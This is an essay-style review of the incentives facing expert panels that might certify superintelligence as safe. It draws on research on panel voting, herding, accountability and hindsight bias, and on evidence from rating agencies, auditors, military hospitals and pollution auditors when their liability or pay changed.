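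A yes vote helps secure W only when it decides the outcome, but it exposes the voter to K whenever the panel approves something bad. Each member of a large panel would therefore prefer to vote no while the others approve a promising innovation. Sometimes a whole field is mistaken, and adding experts does not remove the error. Midjord and colleagues prove that when this can happen, a large enough panel rejects almost every innovation, however small K is. If enough expert opinions always revealed the truth, the preference for voting no would do little harm, because the chance of a wrong approval would shrink as fast as the chance of casting the deciding vote.

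Their second assumption fits superintelligence better, since nobody has built one and all the experts would depend on the same untested theories. The theorem does not establish whether forty members are enough to produce the effect. In small panels, an extra member can make approval more likely, because the extra opinion gives the others more confidence.

The result still holds when more people share the blame, provided each yes-voter's blame shrinks more slowly than one divided by the square root of the number of members. If members split the blame equally, as defendants can with damages but not with a prison sentence, each share shrinks faster than this and the proof no longer applies.

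Discussion does not solve the problem either, because members who all know the same facts still prefer to leave the signing to others. Requiring unanimity removes this temptation, because a single no blocks approval and so nobody can vote no and still benefit from it. Midjord and colleagues show that a panel that shares its information and needs every vote can decide as well as one member who had all forty members' information. The 1.5% figure above is therefore too pessimistic about panels that talk before they vote, at least if their members disagree because they have different information. If members disagree about how much risk is acceptable, sharing information will not make them agree, and the most cautious member will decide.

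Some evidence on real panels comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose advisory committees vote publicly on new drugs. After the blood pressure drug Posicor was linked to more than 140 deaths, newspapers singled out the individual committee members who had voted for it. Midjord and colleagues also find that each additional committee member was associated with a 1.3% lower chance that any one member would vote for approval, or a 30% difference between the smallest and largest committees. This fits their theory, but the estimate comes from a simple regression, and the FDA may convene larger committees for more doubtful drugs.

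Experts may also copy one another to protect their reputations. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers worried about seeming less able can rationally imitate earlier decisions and ignore their own information. In the model, capable people tend to receive similar information, so someone who disagrees looks less capable. *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen) shows that herding can occur in the same model even without that similarity. Worries about reputation could therefore lead a series of experts either to sign or to refuse, depending on who speaks first.

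FDA committee members voted one after another until 2007, when the agency made them vote simultaneously. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, use the change to estimate how many members had followed the votes before theirs. About half were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way, and members did so in around 9% of sequential votes. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to follow earlier votes.

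Unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the change. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 committee meetings, attributes most of this fall to broader discussion. Members could no longer learn from earlier votes, so they asked one another more questions. The committees became slightly more willing to recommend drugs, and fewer of the drugs they recommended later needed a severe safety warning or left the market. This suggests that a panel can become more willing to approve and more accurate at the same time.

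*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* reports that on one FDA device panel, members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, the opposite of what simple copying would produce. However, the analysis covers only meetings that had a minority, so it leaves out the unanimous votes, where copying would have been most complete.

Concern for reputation can sometimes favour approval. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) describes a committee whose members want the public to think them well informed. If people expect the committee to reject a project, approving it suggests that the members had strong evidence and agreed about it, which makes approval more attractive. A superintelligence panel that everyone expected to refuse could be somewhat more inclined to sign for the same reason. But the public in this model never learns whether the project was good. A certifier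 whose mistake could become obvious has much more to fear from approval.

The same theory predicts that committees will hide their disagreements. Visser, Swank and Swank (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, add that committees required to publish transcripts will hold private meetings beforehand. Their case study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee offers suggestive evidence of both predictions. A declaration of "broad scientific consensus" might therefore conceal considerable doubt, and outsiders would struggle to find out how much.

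### Whether reluctance is a fault

Reluctance to certify is useful if L is enormous compared with B, because commercial pressure raises r and extinction would leave nobody to impose b. On the illustrative figures, even a frightened expert is not cautious enough. These conclusions depend on the ratio of L to B, and serious writers disagree about it by several orders of magnitude.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone now alive will eventually die without a great advance in medicine, which superintelligence might provide. He counts only the interests of existing people and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In his simplest model, going ahead raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below about 97%, which corresponds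 to a benefit about 32 times the loss in the threshold formula. He does not claim that a 97% risk is acceptable, and his fuller models allow for safety progress and for extra years being worth less to people who already have many.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a figure between these extremes, suggesting that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It stresses that such estimates are very speculative. Selfish people who valued their own survival would accept a higher risk. An elderly expert who hoped for a cure might have a large private r, which a conflict-of-interest form would not reveal.

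| Society's threshold | Assumption behind it | Frightened expert, who signs below 1% | Protected expert, who signs below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.1% | The loss is 1,000 times the benefit | Too willing | Too willing |
| A few percent | A speculative estimate of humanity's gains and losses | Too cautious | Too willing |
| About 97% | Only people now alive count, and they could live far longer | Too cautious | Too cautious |

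Scientific evidence cannot settle the disagreement over which threshold to use. The low threshold is easier to defend if future generations count, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing. The high one requires both that they do not count and that superintelligence would greatly extend life. It also relies on an average, which can rise even when most people would refuse the gamble. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls Bostrom's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so they must think the loss is more than nine times the benefit.

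A panel that refuses this year can also still approve later. Suppose a year's delay does harm D, because people die who would have lived, and a year of research would reduce the probability of disaster. Waiting is worthwhile when that reduction, multiplied by B + L, is greater than D. If D is 2% of B, and L is 1,000 times B, a reduction of 0.002 percentage points justifies the wait. With the ratio of L to B behind the 97% threshold, the reduction has to be about 1.9 percentage points. Even someone who accepts that ratio should therefore want a delay while safety research is making rapid progress. A fearful panel causes the most harm when research has stalled, or when the remaining risk is too small for further research to reduce it much but still above the panel's own threshold.

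The possibility that development moves elsewhere changes the calculation more. Let q be the chance that a refusal leads someone else to build the technology, and e the probability of disaster if they do. Refusing then carries some risk, and society's threshold becomes (1 − q) × B/(B + L) + q × e. If the original threshold is 0.1%, q is 50% and e is 20%, the new threshold is about 10%. The protected expert would then be about right, and the frightened expert would be far too cautious.

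That result depends on two assumptions that companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate. The first is that approval at home prevents the more dangerous project abroad, though it might instead make foreign governments hurry. The second is that the other project is much more dangerous than the approved one. Panels in several countries could each use this argument, citing the others, and all approve a technology they consider too dangerous. An enforced international ban would reduce q and greatly weaken the argument.

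Where the risk of displacement is real, though, personal exposure gives an expert no reason to consider it, because someone who refuses to certify will rarely face blame for a disaster caused by a foreign project.

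## Laboratory experiments on accountability and hindsight

Psychologists have tested how the prospect of blame affects decisions by comparing people who decide privately with people who expect to justify their decision to someone else. They have also tested how fairly people judge a decision once they know how it turned out. This matters to scientists who certify a technology as safe, because a careful certifier has much less to fear if others can recognise a careful decision after a disaster.

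### A drug that would save more lives than it took

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They varied the drug's expected benefits, its risk of side effects, whether it was already on sale, and whether the subjects felt accountable for their decisions.

Subjects accepted the drug more readily when its benefits were larger and its risks smaller. They were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable. Accountable subjects were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else if the drug was not yet on sale and posed a moderate or high risk, even though it would save many more lives than it took.

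Accountable subjects also thought about the problem in more complex ways, so an observer might have seen their delay as diligence, and it may partly have been that. Tetlock and Boettger attribute the reluctance to people feeling losses more keenly than gains and wanting to avoid blame from whoever bears the losses. In their account, these two tendencies strengthen each other. They add that a choice can look irrational in one ethical framework and be reasonable in another. Someone who thinks it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one could reject the drug even without fearing blame. But the unaccountable subjects presumably held similar moral views, so those views alone cannot explain why accountability made a difference.

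Superintelligence is like the drug that was not yet on sale, because approving it would change the status quo. A panel reviewing AI systems already in wide use might be more willing to tolerate the same level of risk.

No patient took the drug, and the subjects risked embarrassment at most. The experiment therefore shows the direction of the effect under mild pressure, but not how large it would be if the decision-maker could go to prison. The task does have a real counterpart, since Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US drug regulator gives too much weight to the risk of approving bad drugs, partly to avoid blame.

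### When having to answer for a decision helps

How people respond to accountability depends on whether they know their audience's view and whether they have already taken a position. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested three responses. People who know what their audience thinks, and have not yet taken a position, tend to move towards the audience's view because that takes little effort. If they don't know the audience's view, they look for weaknesses in their own reasoning before anyone else can point them out. People who have already committed themselves become defensive and mostly look for arguments that they were right.

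Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, increases it or has no effect. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know what the audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares more about how people reached a decision than about what they decided. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that most kinds of accountability do not help, but "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience" does.

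A panel on superintelligence would struggle to meet these conditions. Its members would know what developers and campaigners wanted, and might side with whichever group could hurt them more. Many leading researchers have also already taken public positions, some by signing the *Statement on Superintelligence* and others by joining companies trying to build it. They would learn of a review after they had formed an opinion, when accountability is more likely to harden a view than to improve it.

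More careful thought can also make a judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked subjects to make predictions from useful information, in some cases mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details weakened accountable subjects' predictions more than those of unaccountable subjects. The accountable subjects seem to have conscientiously tried to use everything they had. Members of an AI panel could make the same mistake if a developer gave them one alarming test result among hundreds of pages of reassuring but irrelevant material.

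The effect of accountability can depend on a person's professional role. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which advertising staff predicted results using market research and their own judgment. Accountability made the staff who managed client accounts rely more on the research, but it made the creative staff rely on it less. Accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. The two groups may have had different ideas of what a good professional does, and accountability may have made each follow its own more closely. Computer scientists and safety engineers on one panel could likewise disagree more if each group expected to answer to its own profession.

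A systematic review by Aleksovska (2019) included 266 experiments on accountability from 211 studies, but Hall (2015) describes the field as "still in the nascent stage", partly because of concerns about its methods. In many of these experiments, accountability means giving a short explanation to a researcher whom the subject will never meet again, which only weakly resembles answering to a court or a parliamentary inquiry.

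### Judging a precaution after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied people who judge a decision afterwards. They gave each of 76 Stanford undergraduates one of three versions of a half-hour recording with slides about a drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris could collect under the bridge and cause a flood, which an operator on duty could prevent by raising the bridge.

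The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. This follows the American judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which people should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. Two other groups heard almost identical evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against it and a flood had damaged a bakery during the bridge's first winter. Both heard an instruction in the recording to judge the probability from what the city knew when it decided. For one of these two groups, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked the subjects to think of other ways events could have turned out.

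| What subjects heard | Number of subjects | Share who thought the operator necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Planning hearing, before any flood | 25 | 24% |
| Trial after the flood | 26 | 57.7% |
| Trial after the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56.0% |

A majority of the trial group found the city negligent for a choice that about three-quarters of the planning group had made. The trial group also estimated a higher yearly chance of a flood than the planning group did.

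Some of this increase could be reasonable. Suppose someone at the hearing thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, which averages 10%. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely if the higher figure is right, so after a flood the average should rise to 12.5%. However, the subjects were told to ignore the flood, because a court has to ask whether the city was careless at the time. The evidence from the time did not strongly favour the operator. The river had reached dangerous levels in only 5 of the previous 60 years, or about 8%. Even if all of those years had brought a flood, the rate would have been below 10%, though ice might have blocked the river at lower levels too.

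Kamin and Rachlinski also concede that some subjects may have decided who should win and then chosen a probability to fit. Among those who found the precaution necessary, the average estimate was about 16% before the flood and 18% after it. Knowing about the flood moved people across the 10% threshold but hardly changed the estimates on either side of it. The defendant would lose the case whether these subjects settled on the probability or the verdict first.

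The judge's warning may have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. With about 25 people in each group, even a drop of 20 percentage points in findings of negligence could easily have gone unnoticed. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the warning was too gentle, because subjects in earlier studies that reduced hindsight bias had to state reasons for a different outcome or list facts that supported one. They propose verdict forms that would require jurors to write down such alternatives. Another proposal would keep the outcome from the jury while it decided about negligence, but jurors at a trial about a disaster would surely guess that something had gone wrong.

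The subjects were students who decided alone, without hearing which side had the burden of proof. But Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies that also found hindsight bias in surgeons and other doctors. Viscusi found in the 1990s that judges were less susceptible to hindsight bias than juries. Rachlinski later took part in experiments in which knowing an outcome affected judges' estimates of its probability but had little effect on their rulings on whether police had good enough grounds for a search. Detailed rules from the many American precedents on searches may have helped, but judges would have no such precedents on certifying superintelligence.

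Bigus and Georgiou summarise later experiments on negligence and report that hindsight bias grows with the severity of the harm. Certifiers would therefore be most exposed to it in a trial after a catastrophe, like the one at L'Aquila.

### Rating a decision by its result

People can judge a decision unfairly even if they do not change their estimate of the risk. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told subjects the exact probabilities that a decision-maker had faced. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The subjects rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from −3 (the decision was an inexcusable mistake) to 3 (the opposite decision would have been inexcusable).

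The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all comparable pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points. The researchers questioned eight subjects afterwards. Seven said outcomes should not count, but they also showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

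That experiment had only 20 subjects, each of whom rated both versions of every case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it in a preregistered study with 692 people recruited online, and gave the successes and failures to separate groups. Outcomes again affected the ratings. The result is therefore fairly secure, at least for members of the public who read short descriptions.

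Two of Baron and Hershey's other experiments are more directly relevant to certifiers. In one, a woman had a 5% chance of having cancer, and she and her doctor had agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also falsely indicate cancer in 20% of healthy patients. A positive result would have raised her chance of cancer to only about 17%, which was too low to justify treatment, so the doctor had no good reason to order the X-ray.

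Subjects preferred the doctor who ordered the X-ray, even though it could not affect the decision. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated a doctor who ordered the X-ray and missed a cancer 11.2, but rated a doctor who skipped it and whose patient was healthy −1.0. Experts who wanted to protect themselves could learn from this to order tests that cannot affect their decision. A long list of such tests could make a panel's certificate look more reliable without making the technology safer.

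The other experiment used gambles for money, and the subjects learned what the rejected option would have paid. They rated a decision about 10 points higher on the same scale when the chosen gamble won than when it lost. They rated a decision to turn down a gamble about 5 points higher when the gamble would have lost than when it would have won. People therefore blame someone for a missed opportunity when they can see it, though less than for an actual loss. If another country built superintelligence and it cured common diseases, a panel that had refused to certify the technology might face a good deal of blame.

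### Judging the process or the outcome

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, describes the choice many managers face between holding people accountable for their efforts and holding them accountable for results. For a certifier, process accountability would mean asking which tests the panel ran, which objections it considered and whether its conclusion followed from the evidence. Outcome accountability would mean asking whether the technology caused harm.

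Research on failing projects gives some support to judging people on how they made a decision. People often keep putting money into a losing project to avoid admitting a mistake. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways to stop this and found that judging the decision process was among the most effective. Making bad results less threatening also worked well, as did setting a minimum target in advance and changing course if the project missed it. Similarly, a panel that saw warning signs after certifying a system might find it easier to withdraw the certificate if it expected questions about its reasoning and had stated beforehand what would change its mind.

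Outcomes can be a better basis for judgment when there are many of them. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports a ten-month tournament in which forecasters could answer up to 137 questions about world politics. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable only for their methods, and their advantage grew over time. Accountability for methods helped forecasters share useful knowledge, and combining the two kinds of accountability kept some of the benefits of each.

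The tournament's forecasters were assessing, in the sense used here, and most of the luck in their results averages out over 137 questions. A panel on superintelligence might make only one decision. If it carelessly cleared a system with a 10% chance of disaster, nine times out of ten it would look as competent as a panel that had correctly found the risk negligible. If a disaster did follow, no one could tell from the outcome alone whether the panel had been careless or just unlucky.

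A panel's decision may therefore depend more on whether it expects to be judged on its process or on the outcome than on whether it expects to be judged at all. This is an inference from several experiments, because the drug experiment did not test whether accountable subjects would have been more willing to approve the drug if they had expected a review of their reasoning. The inference also assumes that the panel believes the review will be fair. Baron and Hershey asked their subjects to rate only the quality of the thinking, but the outcome still affected the ratings. A government that promised to judge only the process might therefore still judge the outcome after a disaster, and experienced experts would know that.

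A review held after the panel had voted but before anyone built the system would avoid this problem, because the reviewers could not know the outcome. It would also be the only kind of review that could still take place if the possible outcome were extinction.

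## What happened when certifiers' liability was raised or lowered

When legislators change the liability of professional certifiers, researchers can compare how the certifiers behaved before and after. Unlike in a laboratory experiment, real money is at stake. But such laws tend to follow a scandal or a financial crisis, so it is hard to separate their effects from those of everything else that changed.

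### The rating agencies' refusal

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. Bonds rated BBB− or better are investment grade, and the rest are speculative grade, or "junk". The borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top rating, AAA, to many complex securities built from mortgages. deHaan (2016) writes in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* that 90% of the AAA-rated collateralised debt obligations (repackaged pools of debt) issued between 2005 and 2007 lost that rating within two years, and that 80% fell to junk.

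Investors had little hope of winning a suit over these ratings. American courts often treated a rating as an opinion protected by the right to free speech, so a claimant had to prove that the agency knew it was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, a claimant had to show only that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. Section 939G of the Act also repealed a rule that had exempted the agencies from liability as experts. An agency whose rating appeared in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities to the public, would now be liable for serious errors in the rating, as an auditor is for those in the accounts.

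This second liability applied only to experts who consented to the use of their work. According to Hamilton (2011), the main agencies announced in the week before the Act took effect that they would not consent. Sellers of asset-backed securities (bonds repaid from a pool of loans) had to disclose any rating on which the sale depended but could not do so without the agencies' consent, and the public market in these securities froze on 22 July. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* describes how Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, had to halt a $1.08 billion sale when four agencies withdrew their ratings from its documents.

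The same day, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, wrote to Ford Credit that they would not recommend action against sellers who left the ratings out. Cross (2010), in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*, presented this as a six-month transition. The agencies were still refusing in November, and a second letter, the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), extended the relief "pending further notice". The relief was still in place more than eleven years later, when Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) asked the SEC to withdraw it.

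The agencies kept publishing bond ratings throughout, but they refused to let their opinions about the chance of default appear in a document for which they could be sued. In the terms used here, they would assess but not certify. No court had yet ruled against an agency under the new provision, so the prospect of liability was enough to make them refuse.

The rating agencies also had little to lose by refusing. Cross noted that few issuers were using the registered market for asset-backed securities at the time, and that the rules for ordinary corporate bonds did not require a rating in the documents. Officials wanted the market to reopen, which gave the agencies a strong bargaining position. Hamilton reports that an attorney general objected that the SEC had other options, such as recognising new agencies willing to accept the liability. The SEC instead removed the need for a signature,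 whereas the British government has offered to cover the liability of some building assessors so that they would sign.

### Ratings after Dodd-Frank

The agencies could still face claims over the ratings they published elsewhere. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, examined whether this exposure made ratings more accurate or merely more cautious. They compared 18,606 rating announcements on the bonds of American non-financial companies from January 2006 to July 2010 with 8,019 from then until May 2012.

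For companies of similar financial strength, the odds of a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before. This modest change would raise a bond's chance of such a rating from 50% to about 54%. The odds of a "false warning", meaning a speculative-grade rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high, which raised the probability by about 14 percentage points for an average bond. Investors also seemed to take bad news from the agencies less seriously. Bond prices fell by an average of 0.65% after a downgrade, compared with 1.02% before the Act. The response to upgrades did not change.

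Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to unequal legal risk. An agency can be sued for an investment-grade rating on a company that fails, but hardly anyone will sue over a junk rating on a company that survives. The threshold model predicts the same shift towards refusal. If the agencies were protecting themselves, the effect should be largest where the two leading agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), had most to lose. Earlier research suggested that this was in industries where Fitch, a smaller rival, had a low market share. In those industries, the odds of a false warning rose by a factor of about eight, compared with 1.35 elsewhere. The effects also grew as the bill came closer to becoming law.

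The evidence that accuracy suffered is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Corporate defaults are rare, so almost any speculative-grade rating counts as a false warning under this definition, even if the agency correctly judged that the company had, say, a 5% chance of defaulting that year. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, before or after the Act, so the study could not detect whether agencies got better at avoiding wrong clearances. The raw share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% because companies' finances improved as the economy recovered. The reported increase appears only after statistical adjustment for that recovery.

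deHaan disputes the conclusion directly. He compared ratings from 2004 to mid-2007 with those given during and after the crisis, and tested whether the agencies had ranked companies correctly by risk as well as how often they were wrong. The ranking improved. Before the crisis, 27.1% of the bonds that defaulted had held an investment-grade rating a year earlier, while afterwards none had. False warnings became less common after the crisis in most of his tests. Lenders did rely less on ratings when they set the terms of loans, but deHaan attributes this to the damage that the failed mortgage ratings had done to the agencies' reputation. His design cannot credit Dodd-Frank with the improvement either, because public criticism and earlier regulation were pushing the agencies in the same direction.

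Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Dimitrov and colleagues' "before" period includes the crisis, when investors reacted unusually strongly to downgrades. *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, by Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, studies 1,180 downgrades and treats the crisis as a separate period. It also separates companies that are simple to rate from complex ones, based on whether the company is a financial firm, how many lines of business it has, and in how many places it operates. The table gives the range of results across these three measures.

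| Period | Average fall in bond price after a downgrade, simple companies | The same, complex companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis, 2003–2007 | 0.50–0.53% | 0.46–0.52% |
| Crisis, December 2007 to July 2010 | 0.96–2.11% | 1.43–2.33% |
| After Dodd-Frank, to May 2014 | 0.73–0.96% | 0.10–0.31% |

After the Act, investors learned more from downgrades of simple companies than they had before the crisis, but no more from downgrades of complex ones. The raw averages even suggest that they learned less from the complex ones. Jankowitsch and colleagues think that the Act made it worthwhile for agencies to investigate simple companies properly, but that investigating complex ones still cost too much. The Act also began to remove regulations that forced investors to use ratings, so liability may not be the only cause of the improvement.

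Another study, *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022), found that when agencies faced greater liability, they waited for a company's accounts to justify an upgrade over more quarters than before. Their upgrades were then less likely to end in a reversal or a default. Downgrades hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that agencies issued needless warnings.

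These studies support the claim that liability made the agencies slower to approve. They do not show that it made ratings worse overall, and it may have improved the ratings of companies that were easy to investigate. The extra caution still hurt some borrowers. Other researchers found that low-rated companies, for which a further downgrade would be expensive, borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies without ratings.

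### Auditors after their liability fell

An auditor who doubts that a company can stay in business for another year has to say so in the audit report, in what accountants call a going-concern warning. Leaving the warning out works much like certifying the company as safe, because investors and lenders take its absence as a sign that the company will survive.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for investors to bring class actions against American auditors and limited what an auditor would usually pay. For example, suppose investors lose $100 million when a company fails, and a court finds the auditor 10% responsible. Before the Act, the auditor could owe the full $100 million if the company had nothing left. After it, the auditor would normally owe $10 million. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*,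 found that shareholders sued auditors less often after the Act and that courts dismissed more of the cases. Better audits could not explain the whole decline in lawsuits.

*Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) examined the last audit reports of 383 listed companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. It compared bankruptcies before and after the 1995 Reform Act, adjusting for each company's size, financial stress and record of default, and found that auditors were less likely to have given a warning after the Act. *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger, 2001), a summary for practising accountants, reports the direction of this change without a percentage. It adds that auditors gave fewer warnings to failing companies with only mild signs of stress, because they had more freedom of judgment there. The Act also wrote into law the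 duty to consider a company's survival, which should have encouraged warnings if it had any effect.

Since all 383 companies failed, the study could detect wrong clearances, where auditors gave no warning, but not any false alarms they avoided. A second study, *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002), examined 1,871 companies in financial difficulty. Auditors warned less often in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less often again in 1999–2000.

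Some of the warnings that auditors stopped giving would have been mistaken. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* followed 2,921 first warnings between 1999 and 2015 and found that only 16.8% of the companies went bankrupt within a year. If the missing warnings were similar, about five in six would have gone to companies that survived at least a year. But *There's No Place Like Home* cites repeated findings that warnings come before only about half of all bankruptcies. Lower liability therefore seems to have led to fewer false alarms but more missed failures, and whether that was an improvement depends on how much harm each does.

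The main weakness of both studies is that neither had a comparison group of auditors unaffected by the Act. The late 1990s were a boom, which may have made auditors more optimistic about struggling companies. Warnings fell a second time between 1996–97 and 1999–2000, when the 1995 Act was already in force, although Congress restricted lawsuits further in 1998. During the global financial crisis, auditors became more likely to warn of bankruptcies, even though the Act had not been repealed. Evidently, bad economic news or criticism of the profession can also affect how readily auditors issue warnings.

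The accounts that auditors approved also suggest that they became less strict. Researchers found that clients of the largest audit firms reported more abnormal accruals after the Act. These accounting adjustments are not explained by a company's ordinary business, and managers can use them to make profits look better. The increase is harder to explain as a welcome fall in false alarms.

### Patients who cannot sue

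The best comparison group in this literature comes from American military hospitals. Since a 1950 Supreme Court decision, active-duty service members have been unable to sue over negligent treatment there, but their spouses and children can, even when the same doctors treat them in the same building.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to estimate how much care doctors provide because of the threat of a claim. Comparing soldiers directly with their families would be misleading, because soldiers are fitter and their commanders want them back at work. They therefore also looked at civilian hospitals, where both groups can sue. When the military closed a hospital on a base, local patients had to use civilian hospitals instead. Soldiers gained the right to sue over their treatment, while their families already had it, so any change in the gap in care between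 the two groups could plausibly be due to liability.

Immunity reduced spending on hospital treatment by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence suggestive. Soldiers are mostly young and healthy, so a small increase in serious errors would be hard to detect, and a hospital closure may affect soldiers and their families differently for reasons unrelated to the law. If the estimate is right, some of the extra care given under the threat of a claim did patients little good, like the useless X-ray that subjects approved of in Baron and Hershey's experiment.

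A later study of childbirth by the same economists complicates this. Doctors seemed to perform more caesareans when the mother could not sue, again without measurable harm. Liability may sometimes discourage an intervention that suits the doctor, so the cautious choice is not always to do more. For a panel of certifiers, the cautious choice is easier to identify because it is to refuse certification.

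The military doctors did not have to pay damages themselves, because families' claims go against the United States government. A successful claim can still lead to an inquiry into the doctor's work and a mark on the doctor's record. The 5% therefore measures how doctors respond to claims that somebody else pays for. This suggests that an indemnity covering an AI panel's legal costs could leave much defensive behaviour in place.

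### Who pays the auditor

In the studies of ratings and audits, clients pay the certifiers, and this may matter as much as liability. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how pollution auditors were paid. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator, and an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

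*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the regulator that randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 control plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, in what are known as back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

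Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Some firms audited plants under both systems and reported more honestly for the plants that did not pay them, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the scheme. Plants audited under the new rules then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer buy a good report.

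This experiment is much stronger evidence than a comparison of years before and after a law, and the effect is also much larger. Its main weakness here is that the treatment combined random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks, so it cannot show how honest the auditors would have been if the plants had kept paying them but someone had checked their readings, or the reverse. Gujarat's audit system may also have been unusually corrupt to begin with, with more room for improvement than a scientific panel would have.

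Some evidence on payment comes from the rating industry, where a few agencies charge investors instead of borrowers. *Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal*, a summary published by the Mike Ilitch School of Business, describes Toscano's comparison of S&P, which borrowers pay, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. After Dodd-Frank, S&P's ratings were lower than Egan-Jones's, especially for the large borrowers that bring in the most revenue. S&P also made fewer large changes and reversals, which Toscano interprets as greater accuracy. This suggests that liability can counteract some of the bias that arises when clients pay. However, Egan-Jones is not a clean comparison group, because it was a registered agency and the Act applied to it too. Fewer such changes can also mean that an agency is slow to react.

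A lawsuit follows only when a certifier has been too lenient and someone has been harmed, but a back-check reveals errors in either direction, whether or not there was an accident. It would have caught an auditor who invented a violation to be safe as easily as one who hid a real one.

### From thousands of judgments to one

Changes in liability had modest effects on certifiers who had to keep producing judgments, such as a 1.19-fold change in the odds of a junk rating or a 5% change in hospital spending. More liability generally made them more cautious, and less made them more willing to clear a company. In 2010, when the agencies could decline to put their names to something and still carry on with their other business, they all declined. A scientist on an AI panel is closer to the agencies' position in 2010, because the panel would be a small part of a career and no income would depend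 on signing. That refusal may therefore be a better guide to how scientists would respond than the small statistical effects.

The SEC dropped its demand within a day because it wanted bond sales to resume. The comparison fails here, because a government that supported the ban on superintelligence would have no reason to get around a panel's refusal to certify it. A government that wanted to end the ban might do as the SEC did and drop the signature requirement, which would leave the public without the assurance that the requirement was meant to provide.

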